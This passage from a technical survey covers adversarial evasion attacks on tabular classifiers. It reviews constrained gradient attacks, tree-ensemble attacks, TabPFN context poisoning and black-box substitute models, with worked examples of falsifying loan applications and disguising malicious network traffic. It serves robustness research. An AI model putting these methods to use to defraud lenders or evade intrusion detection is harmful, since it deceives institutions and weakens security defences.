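| Random forest | 42.11 | 4.18 | 48.03 | 4.27 | 41.61 | 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.77 | 0.76 | 37.65 | 0.85 | 35.39 | 44.13 |
| Convolutional network | 23.19 | 0.07 | 54.69 | 0.16 | 23.83 | 9.98 |

FGSM and BIM lost nearly all their effect, while JSMA kept much of its effect on most of these models. Grini and colleagues say JSMA did better because it changes only a few inputs. This makes sense, since a block the attack never changes stays valid.

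The filter may also have favoured JSMA. The text requires exactly one active category, but the printed algorithm checks only that at least one permitted service and one permitted flag equal 1. A row with two active services, the kind of error JSMA makes, could therefore pass.

Other details could make the 80.3% too high. The paper describes rounding binary values, but its algorithm converts them to integers, which usually drops the fraction. A protocol input that FGSM had lowered from 1 to 0.9 would then become 0, and the filter would reject a row that rounding could have saved. The algorithm also keeps only TCP rows, so valid rows for other protocols would fail. The paper doesn't report ε either. If ε was below 0.5, taking the largest entry as the category would have restored every category that FGSM or BIM had altered, although the repaired rows might no longer have fooled the model. The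 study is good evidence that unmodified attacks often produce impossible rows, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the filter.

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) runs FGSM and other attacks on intrusion data without enforcing one-hot blocks or whole numbers. It describes its results as stress tests of the classifier because the altered rows may not match any real traffic.

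## Fixed columns and rules between columns: adapting the attacks

A row can be impossible to submit even when every column holds an allowed value. Some columns are fixed. A loan applicant can't edit the late payments on file at a credit bureau, and Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 features of the Lending Club data as fixed because the lender controls them. Other columns can change in only one direction. In CTU, a set of network records that includes botnet traffic, the attacker can add connections but not remove them.

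Rules also link columns to each other. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example total debt = mortgage debt + credit card debt. Some rules are inequalities. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. Others are conditional. If a web address contains "http", for instance, it must also contain a slash.

### Masks

A mask m is a list with a 1 for each input the attacker can change and a 0 for each fixed one. FGSM multiplies it into the step, entry by entry:

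x′ = x + ε · m · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

BIM applies the same mask at every step, and JSMA removes the fixed inputs from its search. If a fixed column is categorical, the mask has to cover all of its one-hot inputs.

If a column's value can only increase, FGSM keeps the change only if it is positive, and JSMA uses only the saliency map for increases. BIM should clip the value to between xᵢ and xᵢ + ε rather than ignore every downward step, because a value that has risen by two steps can fall by one and still be above the original.

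Suppose the credit bureau supplies the late payments in the loan example, so the attacker can't change them. FGSM's effect on the score falls from 10ε to 8ε, so ε must exceed 0.10 instead of 0.08. JSMA with θ = −0.25 is unaffected, because it changed only the debt ratio. If the bank also calculates the debt ratio from its own records, FGSM needs an ε above 0.20. JSMA with θ = 0.25 now needs two iterations, which raise income from 0.40 to 0.65 and then to 0.90.

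With FGSM, the attacker could also run the attack without a mask and restore the fixed columns afterwards. The result is the same because FGSM changes each column independently. This doesn't work for BIM, because its later gradients would be computed on rows whose fixed columns had already changed. JSMA might use all its allowed changes on fixed columns, in which case restoring them would return the original row.

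### Why rules need more than a mask

Suppose an applicant has a mortgage of $150,000, card debt of $10,000 and total debt of $160,000. The columns have ranges of $400,000, $50,000 and $450,000. The model counts a larger mortgage in the applicant's favour and larger card or total debt against them. FGSM with ε = 0.02 then produces a mortgage of $158,000, card debt of $9,000 and total debt of $151,000. The mortgage and card debt now add up to $167,000, which is $16,000 more than the $151,000 in the total debt column.

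JSMA with θ = −1 might reduce the card debt to zero without changing any other column. That breaks the rule too, because changing only one column of a sum always does. But JSMA can break only the rules that involve the few columns it changed, whereas FGSM and BIM can break any rule that involves a changeable column. The rows JSMA produces therefore usually need less repair.

When one column is an exact formula of others, the attacker can leave it out of the attack and recompute it. The derivatives of the other columns then have to include their effect on the total. If g is a derivative and R a column's range, the derivative for the mortgage becomes

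g_mortgage + g_total · R_mortgage / R_total

If the score's derivatives are +1 for the mortgage and −2 for total debt, this gives 1 − 2 × 400/450 = −0.78. The result is negative, so the attacker should lower the mortgage, although plain FGSM raised it.

Constrained iterative FGSM is BIM with these limits built into each step:

1. Compute the gradient at the current row, including any effects through recomputed columns.
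2. Apply the mask and take a step of size α.
3. Clip each input to its ε limit, its range and any one-way limit.
4. Recompute the columns that have exact formulas.
5. Check the limits again, because a recomputed column may have passed its own.

Rules that are inequalities or conditions don't always provide a formula for recomputing one column from the others. The published attacks handle these rules by restricting the search, calling a constraint solver or adding penalties to the loss for breaking them.

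### Adaptive JSMA and primary features

Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues restrict the search in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their Adaptive JSMA first removes the need to choose between increasing and decreasing inputs. At each iteration, it considers both changes for every input and makes the one with the highest score.

The printed condition for decreasing an input contains a mistake, which also appears in the preprint *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020). The target's derivative should be negative and the sum of the other classes' derivatives positive, but the printed sum repeats the target's derivative instead. Both requirements can't hold at once, so an attack coded exactly as printed would never lower an input.

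The attack then handles rules through primary features, whose values limit the values other features can take. In network records these are the transport protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP. The researchers learn the rules from the training data and allow a value under a protocol if at least one training row contains both. On NSL-KDD, the set of connection records from the previous section, this allows 112 inputs under TCP, 27 under UDP and 29 under ICMP.

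Suppose the attack starts from a UDP record and chooses to change its service to FTP, which runs only over TCP. The algorithm then:

1. switches the protocol from UDP to TCP;
2. limits the rest of the search to inputs allowed under TCP;
3. sets every input that TCP doesn't allow to 0.

If several protocols allow the new value but the current one doesn't, the algorithm picks the protocol with the highest saliency score. This method suits rules of the form "if the protocol is TCP, these values are possible". It can't express a sum such as total debt, and it checks each value only against the protocol, so it may allow combinations of values in other columns that never occur.

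The researchers tested the attack on NSL-KDD, which has 41 features and five classes, and on UNSW-NB15, a newer set with 48 features and ten classes. They split each training set into five parts and trained a neural network on each part. Average test accuracy was 77% on NSL-KDD and 75% on UNSW-NB15. They then tried to make malicious records look harmless:

| Data | White-box success across five networks |
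|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 99–100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 100% |
| MNIST digits, no rules | 99–100% |
| Traffic-sign images, no rules | 94–99% |

For one network trained on NSL-KDD, the attack changed about four inputs on average. It nearly always succeeded on three of the four kinds of malicious traffic but succeeded on only 4% of "user to root" attacks, in which an ordinary user tries to gain administrator rights.

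These networks were weak even before the attack. That network had misclassified 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious records in its test data (39%) as harmless. Nearly all the altered records relied on two changes, which set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised a count of file accesses. Both were strongly associated with harmless traffic in the data. After such changes, a record can obey the protocol rules but no longer describe an attack that would work.

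To address that objection, Sheatsley and colleagues froze random sets of features and attacked 317 records under 55,723 different masks. The success rate began to fall when about 12 features remained free, and it was just under 50% with five. This shows that the weakness isn't confined to one or two columns. But the features that define a real attack aren't random, so freezing them could have a different effect.

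### Learned spaces and constraint solvers

Mathov and colleagues (2022) run a version of JSMA in a continuous space learned from the data. A trained encoder turns each row of numbers and categories into continuous values, so the attack can take derivatives even where the original column is categorical. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) say the encoder captures relations between columns, while Simonetto and colleagues list the attack as not supporting them. These descriptions can both be right if the first refers to learned patterns and the second to exact rules. An encoder may learn that mortgage and total debt rise together without guaranteeing that the individual debts add up exactly to the total.

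A solver can give that guarantee for any rule it receives. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) learns the rules with Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a training row breaks. Suppose the data contain SSH and DNS over TCP, and DNS and NTP over UDP. The surviving rules then require TCP for SSH and UDP for NTP. For their tests, the researchers kept the least restrictive family of rules to give the attacker as much room as possible.

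The Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP) attack combines PGD with JSMA. Like PGD, it takes repeated steps of size α, but each step changes only the feature with the highest saliency score, in whichever direction helps the attack.

If the final row breaks a rule, a solver looks for a nearby valid one. It keeps the values that satisfy the most rules, frees a set percentage of the others and searches for replacements. Freeing too few values may leave no valid row to find, while freeing too many may let the replacements undo the attack. The researchers designed CSP after finding that the solver often failed on rows from PGD, which they suspected of changing too many inputs.

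### CaFA

CaFA also ends with a solver, but its main attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to mixed columns. It starts from a random row within the limit and repeats these steps up to 100 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Move each numeric column by α times its range, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Round whole numbers, and choose each category from gradients added up over all the steps so far.
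4. Clip the row to the columns' ranges and the ε limit.
5. Stop if the model's prediction is now wrong.

Ben-Tov and colleagues set ε to 1/30 of each column's range, which rules out any change to the late payments in the loan example. The ε limit doesn't apply to categories, so TabPGD can switch them even though ε is far below the 0.5 that ordinary BIM would need.

A second stage reduces how many columns change. After each run, it multiplies each column's change by its derivative and divides by the column's range. The column with the lowest result contributed least, so the attack freezes it and runs again, up to 30 times. This cut the number of changed columns by as much as half. On average, successful valid rows needed changes to 15–30% of the columns.

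CaFA learns its rules as denial constraints, each listing conditions that can't all hold for a pair of rows. In the Lending Club data, for example, two loans can't have the same sub-grade and different grades. The attacker checks an altered row by pairing it with rows from the training data. The software keeps a constraint if no more than 1% of the training pairs break it, so a few faulty records don't cause a useful rule to be discarded.

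The researchers compared the learned rules on a bank marketing dataset. They broke four known rules on purpose and counted how many of the altered rows each set rejected:

| Rules | Number | Real rows accepted | Deliberately broken rows rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

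So a row that passes Valiant's rules could easily be impossible. The chosen denial constraints are much stricter, but they also reject more than a tenth of real rows.

With the denial constraints in force, CaFA produced more rows that were both valid and misclassified than PGD or two earlier constrained attacks on all three datasets tested. The researchers also tried to turn its output into working web pages by editing the code and addresses of 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the altered rows. They succeeded with up to six of the pages (about 55%).

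Adding the learned rules didn't improve that result compared with just changing fewer columns. The software had missed finer relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page. Keeping changes few and small was a better guide to what the researchers could build than following the learned rules.

### From CPGD to CAPGD and CAA

Constrained PGD (CPGD), which Simonetto and others introduced in 2022, adds the rules to the loss. Each rule becomes a penalty that is 0 when the row obeys it and grows as the row moves further from obeying it:

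| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | The size of the difference between a and b |
| a ≤ b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Both of two rules | The sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | The smaller of their penalties |

Lending Club loans run for 36 or 60 months. Suppose an altered row has a 48-month loan and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10. Its penalty is 14, because the term is 12 months from the nearest allowed value and the open accounts exceed the total by 2. The attack changes rows to raise the model's loss minus the total penalty. Raising the loss can conflict with lowering the penalty, so the altered rows may still break the rules.

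Simonetto and colleagues designed CAPGD to fix CPGD's low success rate. Besides the adaptive step size and second starting point described in the section on BIM, it adds momentum and an improved repair step. With momentum, each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The repair step enforces each equality by overwriting the column on its left side with the value on its right, so it would reset total debt to the sum of the two debts. CAPGD still relies on the penalties for inequalities. If a repair takes the row past the ε limit, the next iteration brings it back.

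They also built CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then applies MOEVA, a slower genetic search, to the rows where CAPGD failed. The tests covered five types of neural network on each of four datasets, with an L2 limit of 0.5. They attacked only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as botnet traffic, and counted an invalid row as a failed attack. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the five networks:

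| Data | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Lending Club | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Botnet traffic (CTU) | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Intensive-care survival | 72.3–79.7% | 71.5–77.5% | 10.2–65.1% | 5.3–63.8% |

CPGD fooled the networks on only 132 rows, and LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, on three. CAPGD succeeded on all of these rows and on 6,597 others.

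CPGD may have done badly because its steps were too small. With the ten iterations used here, the printed schedule gives steps of 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. If each gradient is scaled to length 1, as is usual under an L2 limit, CPGD can move a total of only about 0.11ε, a ninth of the distance the limit allows. CAPGD, by contrast, starts with a step of 2ε.

Results from removing CAPGD's components one at a time also fit this explanation. On one Lending Club network, CPGD left accuracy at 68.3% and CAPGD cut it to 0.2%. Accuracy was 5.3% without the repair step and 1.1% without the adaptive step size, so neither component comes close to explaining the gap between CPGD and CAPGD.

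CAA reduced classifier accuracy the most, or tied for the most, in 19 of the 20 tests. It took as little as a fifth of the time that MOEVA needed alone, because CAPGD had already found adversarial examples for the easier rows.

### Fooling the model and obeying the rules

A single success rate may not show whether an attack failed to fool the model or produced impossible rows. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) reports the two separately on Lending Club data. The paper's method, CARDIFF, alternates PGD steps with refinement by a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy data back into realistic data. During refinement, it also follows the gradient of the rule violations.

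| Attack | Model accuracy | Average rule violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CAPGD fooled the model most often but had the largest violations, more than five times those of PGD, which ignores the rules. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAPGD's earlier results. The violation score adds up squared errors over six rules, so a few rows with very large errors can dominate the average even if many others are valid. The comparison doesn't give the share of rows that obeyed every rule, which would show whether the results conflict. CARDIFF's average is also above 0, so some of its rows broke rules. CARDIFF also needs smooth rules, so it is unsuitable for many conditions on categories.

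In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used CAA to test more than 200 models on five datasets. They found that a model's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of its robustness. Under standard training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was also unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. A developer who tests only with plain PGD, which ignores the rules, could therefore choose the wrong model.

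Ignoring the rules can bias a test in either direction. If impossible rows count as successes, the model looks weaker than it is. If the test discards them, the model looks stronger than it is, because an attack that respected the rules might have found a valid row that fools the model.

The benchmark's main defence is adversarial training, which adds altered rows to the training data. On Lending Club, it raised one network's accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 70.3%, but another network's accuracy without any attack fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding synthetic rows, but no method of generating them was best for every dataset and network.

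### Do the rules protect a model?

For a fixed model and ε, adding a rule can only remove rows the attacker could use, so a perfect attack can't do better with the rule than without it. The dispute is about how many rows that fool the model are left.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* concludes that the rules give substantial protection. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke them, and enforcing them raised accuracy under attack by as much as 34%. The Adaptive JSMA paper, which shares three authors with it, concludes the opposite. Its attack succeeded about as often on network records, which must follow such rules, as on images, although the researchers had expected the rules to help.

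The results differ partly because the studies set different requirements and scored attacks differently. Adaptive JSMA limited the number of changed inputs but let each one change by a large amount, and its rules left many options for TCP traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues further restricted the attacker by keeping every value within the range already seen for the row's own class. When their solver failed to find a valid row, they counted the original attack as a correct classification, so some of the measured protection may come from the solver's failures.

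Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by running CaFA on the same phishing data with rules from Valiant's algorithm. CaFA produced valid, misclassified rows in 87.6% of attempts, while the 2021 study reported 60.0% for both CSP and the PGD variant. They conclude that the rules do less to stop attacks than that study suggested. The comparison isn't exact, because their own version of that PGD variant reached only 32.4%. The rules from Valiant's algorithm are also very permissive, at least on the bank data, so a high success rate under them doesn't show that an attack would succeed under the real rules.

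How much protection the rules seem to give can depend heavily on the attack. On the CTU data, which have 360 rules, CAPGD failed on all five networks, so the protection seemed complete when judged by that attack alone. MOEVA, however, reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to 0%. With ten times as many search iterations, it reduced two more to zero, while the last two stayed robust.

The number of rules doesn't predict how well an attack works either. The malware data in TabularBench have only seven rules, but most of the 24,222 features appear in each one, and CAA lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The phishing data have 14 rules and were much easier to attack. The malware models may be robust because the rules tie so many columns together, or CAA may be poor at searching so many features under such rules.

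Any protection from these rules also depends on something enforcing them. For network traffic, the protocol enforces some of them, because a computer can't send a UDP packet with TCP flags. A loan applicant can list debts that don't add up to the stated total, and the rule stops them only if the lender checks the sum.

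## Models that give no useful gradient

White-box access gives an attacker the model's structure and parameters, but not necessarily a useful gradient. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree with a single rule, which refuses applicants whose scaled debt ratio is above 0.55 and approves the rest. An attacker who knows this rule knows the whole model, and can see that an applicant at 0.60 only has to lower the reported ratio by 0.05 to get the loan.

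None of the three attacks finds that change. The tree gives the same output at 0.599, 0.600 and 0.601, so its derivative there is zero. FGSM and BIM therefore return the original row whatever ε is. JSMA gives every column a saliency score of 0, so it selects none to change.

PGD can seem to work because it starts from a random point. With ε = 0.1, the debt ratio starts between 0.50 and 0.70, and one start in four lands at 0.55 or below. Ten restarts would therefore succeed 94% of the time, the same rate as ten random guesses in that range.

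### Forests and boosted trees

Tree models for tabular data usually combine many trees. Each tree sends the row through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds a number. A random forest averages these numbers. Boosted-tree models such as XGBoost add them up and, as *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains, apply a sigmoid to turn the sum into a probability. Gradient boosting uses a gradient to choose each new tree during training, but that gradient isn't a derivative with respect to the row.

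Suppose three trees each add a number to an applicant's score, and the lender approves scores above 0:

- The 0.55 tree adds −2 if the debt ratio is above 0.55, and +1 otherwise.
- The 0.45 tree adds −1 if the debt ratio is above 0.45, and +1 otherwise.
- The income tree adds +1 if income is above 0.50, and −1 otherwise.

These splits create six regions. The last column gives the L∞ distance to each region for an applicant with an income of 0.40 and a debt ratio of 0.60.

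| Debt ratio | Income | Score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.55 | Up to 0.50 | −4 | Refuse | 0 |
| Above 0.55 | Above 0.50 | −2 | Refuse | 0.10 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Up to 0.50 | −1 | Refuse | 0.05 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Above 0.50 | +1 | Approve | 0.10 |
| Up to 0.45 | Up to 0.50 | +1 | Approve | 0.15 |
| Up to 0.45 | Above 0.50 | +3 | Approve | 0.15 |

The score is constant within each region, so the gradient is still zero. But an attacker who can read the trees can see that the false report requiring the smallest change has a debt ratio of 0.55 and an income just above 0.50.

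With hundreds of trees there are far too many regions to list. Finding the smallest successful change is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. An exact method does exist: it writes the trees as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gives that to a solver. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, propose a faster approximate search called LT-Attack:

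1. Find any row that fools the model, and note which leaf it reaches in each tree.
2. List the combinations that differ in one tree's leaf, leaving out any that no row could reach.
3. Of those that still fool the model, move to the one whose region is closest to the original row.
4. Repeat until no single swap gets closer.

In the loan example, the search might start from an income of 0.90 and a debt ratio of 0.20, which score +3. The nearest point in that region is 0.15 from the original row. Swapping the leaf in the 0.45 tree leads to a region that scores +1 and is 0.10 away. The leaf in the 0.55 tree can't be swapped instead, because no debt ratio is both above 0.55 and at most 0.45. No swap from the new region brings the row closer to the original and keeps the approval, so the search stops, and in this case it has found the best answer.

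Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with the exact method and with HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only the model's decisions. The table gives the average L∞ change needed to fool boosted trees on four tabular datasets, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1:

| Data | HopSkipJump | LT-Attack | Exact minimum | LT-Attack time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.256 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
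| Diabetes | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.002 s | 0.084 s |
| Forest cover | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.036 s | 52 min |

On the physics data, a change of 0.4% of each column's range was enough to change the prediction, so a model on which FGSM has no effect can still be very fragile. LT-Attack did worse on images, where its changes were up to about twice the smallest that would work. It also lets every input take any value, so an attacker would still have to keep whole numbers whole, use valid categories and satisfy the rules between columns.

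### Breaks around a neural network

A neural network can have the same problem if its preprocessing isn't smooth. Suppose a lender groups incomes into $25,000 bands and gives the network the band number. One more dollar usually leaves the band unchanged, so the derivative with respect to income is zero. The attacker can get around this by computing the gradient with respect to the band number and, if a higher band helps, reporting the lowest income in that band. An applicant who earns $80,000 has to claim $100,000, but one who earns $99,000 only has to add $1,000. The limit on the change therefore has to apply to the raw income, not the band.

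Category codes cause a different break. Many networks store rent, mortgage and own as 0, 1 and 2, and use the code to look up a short list of learned numbers called an embedding. The code works as an address, so 0.1 means nothing and there is no derivative with respect to it. The loss does have a gradient g with respect to the embedding e, and the estimated effect of switching categories is

(e_new − e_old) · g

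Suppose the embeddings are (0.2, −0.5) for renting, (0.9, −0.6) for a mortgage and (0.6, 0.1) for owning, and g is (1, 2). For a renter, switching to a mortgage should raise the loss by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and switching to owning should raise it by 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6, so the attacker would try owning first. Running FGSM on the embedding itself would produce a vector that matches no category.

Outputs can also saturate. If the score in the original loan model were −20 instead of −0.8, the approval probability would be about 0.000000002. The gradient would also be tiny, but FGSM could still work because it uses only the sign. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the refusal probability to exactly 1, and the gradient may then be exactly 0, depending on how the software computes the loss. Differentiating the score instead of the probability avoids this.

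There is no "after the break" inside a tree, but the attacker can replace its hard splits with smooth ones. For the one-split tree, a smooth version of the refusal probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−(debt ratio − 0.55)/τ))

where τ sets the width of the slope. With τ = 0.05, the applicant at 0.60 has a refusal probability of 0.73 and a derivative of 3.9, so FGSM correctly lowers the debt ratio. With τ = 0.001, the derivative is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and the slope has practically vanished again. A very large τ has the opposite problem, because the smooth model no longer resembles the tree. Castiglione and colleagues attack whole tree ensembles by smoothing them in this way.

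The attacker can also use a differentiable substitute. For rounding, they can round as usual when running the model but treat the derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. For a whole tree ensemble, they can train a neural network to imitate it and use that network's gradients. The attack succeeds only if the original model's prediction changes.

### Robust model or failed attack?

An attack that does nothing leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, which can make a vulnerable model look robust. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost with ZOO, which estimates each derivative by changing an input slightly and measuring the loss, and with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. On phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 98.1% without an attack. Averaged over values of ε up to 0.30, it was 98.0% under ZOO and 36.2% under Square Attack. On a set of network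 records, the averages were 88.6% under ZOO and 29.9% under Square Attack.

ZOO did worse than Square Attack despite making many more queries, 980 per row on the phishing data compared with 150. Its small test changes usually stay inside the same leaves, so it measures no difference. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 left XGBoost's average accuracy on the phishing data unchanged. ZOO did somewhat better against a random forest. Square Attack was more successful, but many of its altered rows probably couldn't describe a real web address, because the phishing columns mostly hold two or three distinct values.

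A tree ensemble that survives an attack may also really be robust. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested random forests and XGBoost on network traffic, letting the attacker change 42 columns, such as the size and timing of the packets it sends. One of the attacks finds the split thresholds within ε of the row's current value in a column. It tries values just below and just above each threshold, up to 24 per column, as well as both ends of the allowed range, and keeps the value with the lowest attack score. It repeats this for every column, making three passes in total. On the one-split tree, this attack would find the threshold at 0.55 immediately.

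Both models still detected 99.7% of the malicious traffic at ε = 0.2, a limit that lets the value in a typical column almost double. Searches that change one column at a time can miss changes that only work together, so Zaro also ran an exact mixed-integer search, which confirmed the result. This robustness is narrow, since XGBoost detected on average only 40.2% of an attack family when that whole family was missing from the training data.

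Nassiri and colleagues got a very different result for XGBoost on another version of the same traffic data. They trained a neural network to imitate XGBoost's probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD on the network and tested the altered rows on XGBoost. At ε = 0.30, these rows changed XGBoost's answer 38.5 percentage points more often than random noise of the same size did. Their attacker could change all 75 columns, including the server's replies, and they trained XGBoost on 2,000 rows instead of about 120,000. The two studies also scaled the columns differently. Neither study isolates the cause, but the contrast is a good reason not to call tree models robust or fragile in general.

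Random noise is a useful baseline in any such test. If it causes misclassification as often as the gradient attack does, the gradient isn't helping. The gradient is also suspect if an attack that uses only the model's outputs beats one with full access, or if adversarial examples made for another model work better than direct attacks.

### Kernel machines

A kernel machine classifies a row by adding up its similarities to every training row, each multiplied by a learned weight. With the usual similarity functions it has a gradient almost everywhere, so FGSM and BIM can run on it. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that kernel machines withstood attacks on images better than ordinary neural networks did, by up to 40 percentage points.

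The evidence on tables is weaker. They used CaFA, the constrained attack described in the previous section, on a neural network, kernel ridge regression (a standard kernel machine) and a recursive feature machine, which also learns how to weight the columns. The table gives accuracy before the attack and after it at ε = 0.03:

| Data | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
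|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8% → 38.1% | 92.6% → 36.8% | 95.2% → 56.4% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8% → 80.8% | 89.7% → 85.6% | 89.7% → 66.2% |
| Adult census | 84.3% → 61.3% | 72.4% → 45.4% | 80.8% → 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the phishing and bank data. At this ε, however, on each dataset only one of the two kernel models beat the network, and it was a different model each time. The accuracies after the attack also cover only the altered rows that passed the validity checks, so the three models were scored on different rows.

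The study includes an example of a gradient that exists but is misleading. Random feature classifiers approximate kernel machines and run faster. On one set of images, with ε at 8 grey levels, the version based on the Laplacian kernel kept 84.6% accuracy under PGD but only 30.1% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing outputs on either side of the input. The Laplacian version's output oscillates very rapidly in places, so the slope at a single point is a poor guide to how the output changes over a larger step. SPSA is less affected because it measures differences over a longer distance. On a similar classifier built from the smoother Gaussian kernel, PGD did more damage than SPSA, as expected of an attack that uses exact gradients.

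### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are large networks pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. To use one on a new table, a user gives it labelled training rows, called the context, and the row to classify. The model predicts that row's class without further training. The prediction is differentiable with respect to the row being classified, but the gradient depends on the context, so a white-box attacker needs both the parameters and the context.

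Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFNv2 and TabICL with seven other models on three datasets. They attacked only rows of the class an attacker would want to escape, with ε = 0.5 and a context of up to 10,000 rows. They used CAPGD, which follows the gradient, and CAA, which adds a genetic search. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, under CAPGD and under CAA:

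| Model | Lending Club | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0% | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2% | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2% | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2% | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3% | 97.4 / – / 16.3% | 80.4 / – / 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5% | 95.9 / – / 48.3% | 49.3 / – / 11.0% |
| STG, a neural network | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6% | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9% | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6% |

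The dashes mark the tree models, on which CAPGD can't run. CAA can run on them because its genetic search needs only the model's probabilities. Under CAA, the foundation models were about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG.

TabICL looks fairly robust on phishing addresses when tested only with CAPGD, but the genetic search lowers its accuracy from 82.9% to 20.2%. Testing only with CAPGD can also make a defence look better than it is. Djilani and colleagues replaced context rows with adversarial versions, without changing the model's parameters. When they made those rows with CAPGD, TabPFNv2's accuracy on phishing addresses rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA. Rows made with CAA raised accuracy under CAA to 69.4%.

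They also measured how much the attacker gains from knowing the context. On Lending Club, TabPFNv2's accuracy was 9.2% when the attacker had the exact context and 46.0% when the attacker had a tenth of it. On the intensive-care data, the two accuracies were much closer, at 30.8% and 36.9%.

In *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) ran FGSM and PGD directly on TabPFN v2. On synthetic data, TabPFN withstood large FGSM steps better than logistic regression or a support vector machine, but most of that advantage disappeared under PGD. On a breast cancer dataset with 142 test rows, TabPFN seemed robust even to PGD. With ε = 0.5, 20 steps and 10 restarts, PGD fooled it on only 24 rows, compared with 94 for logistic regression. But 91 of the 94 perturbed rows that fooled logistic regression also fooled TabPFN, so PGD had missed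 most of the successful perturbations within the limit.

Scholten found a similar pattern on a spam dataset, though with FGSM as the direct attack. Results on three other datasets were more mixed. On the breast cancer data, adding restarts helped PGD more consistently than adding steps, which suggests that PGD was getting stuck.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports better results for TabPFN. Across 49 datasets, its average accuracy was higher than XGBoost's under all eight kinds of disturbance tested, with the widest gap at 82.8% against 78.2%. But TabPFN was already 2.6 points ahead on clean data, and its lead shrank in five of the eight cases. The disturbances include irrelevant extra columns and distorted scales, so the comparison doesn't measure how well either model withstands an attacker who searches for changes that make it misclassify a particular row.

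Attackers can also manipulate the context without using a gradient. Nassiri and colleagues altered 10 of the 2,000 context rows by setting certain columns to an extreme value and labelling the rows harmless. When they put the same values into malicious rows, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of them as harmless and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless.

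## Attacking without the model's parameters

A loan applicant rarely has the parameters of the bank's model. They may have an online quote form that returns a probability, a form that returns only yes or no, or a paper application that gets one reply by letter. FGSM, BIM and JSMA all need derivatives, so the attacker has to compute them on a model of their own or estimate them from the bank's answers.

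### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build a substitute model from labels alone. The attacker starts with a few inputs of the right kind and then:

1. submits them and records the class that the target model gives each one;
2. trains a substitute on these pairs;
3. uses the substitute's Jacobian to make a new input from each existing one;
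4. submits the new inputs, retrains the substitute on the larger set and repeats;
5. runs FGSM or JSMA on the finished substitute and submits the results to the target.

The formula for a new input is

x_new = x + λ · sign(J_c(x))

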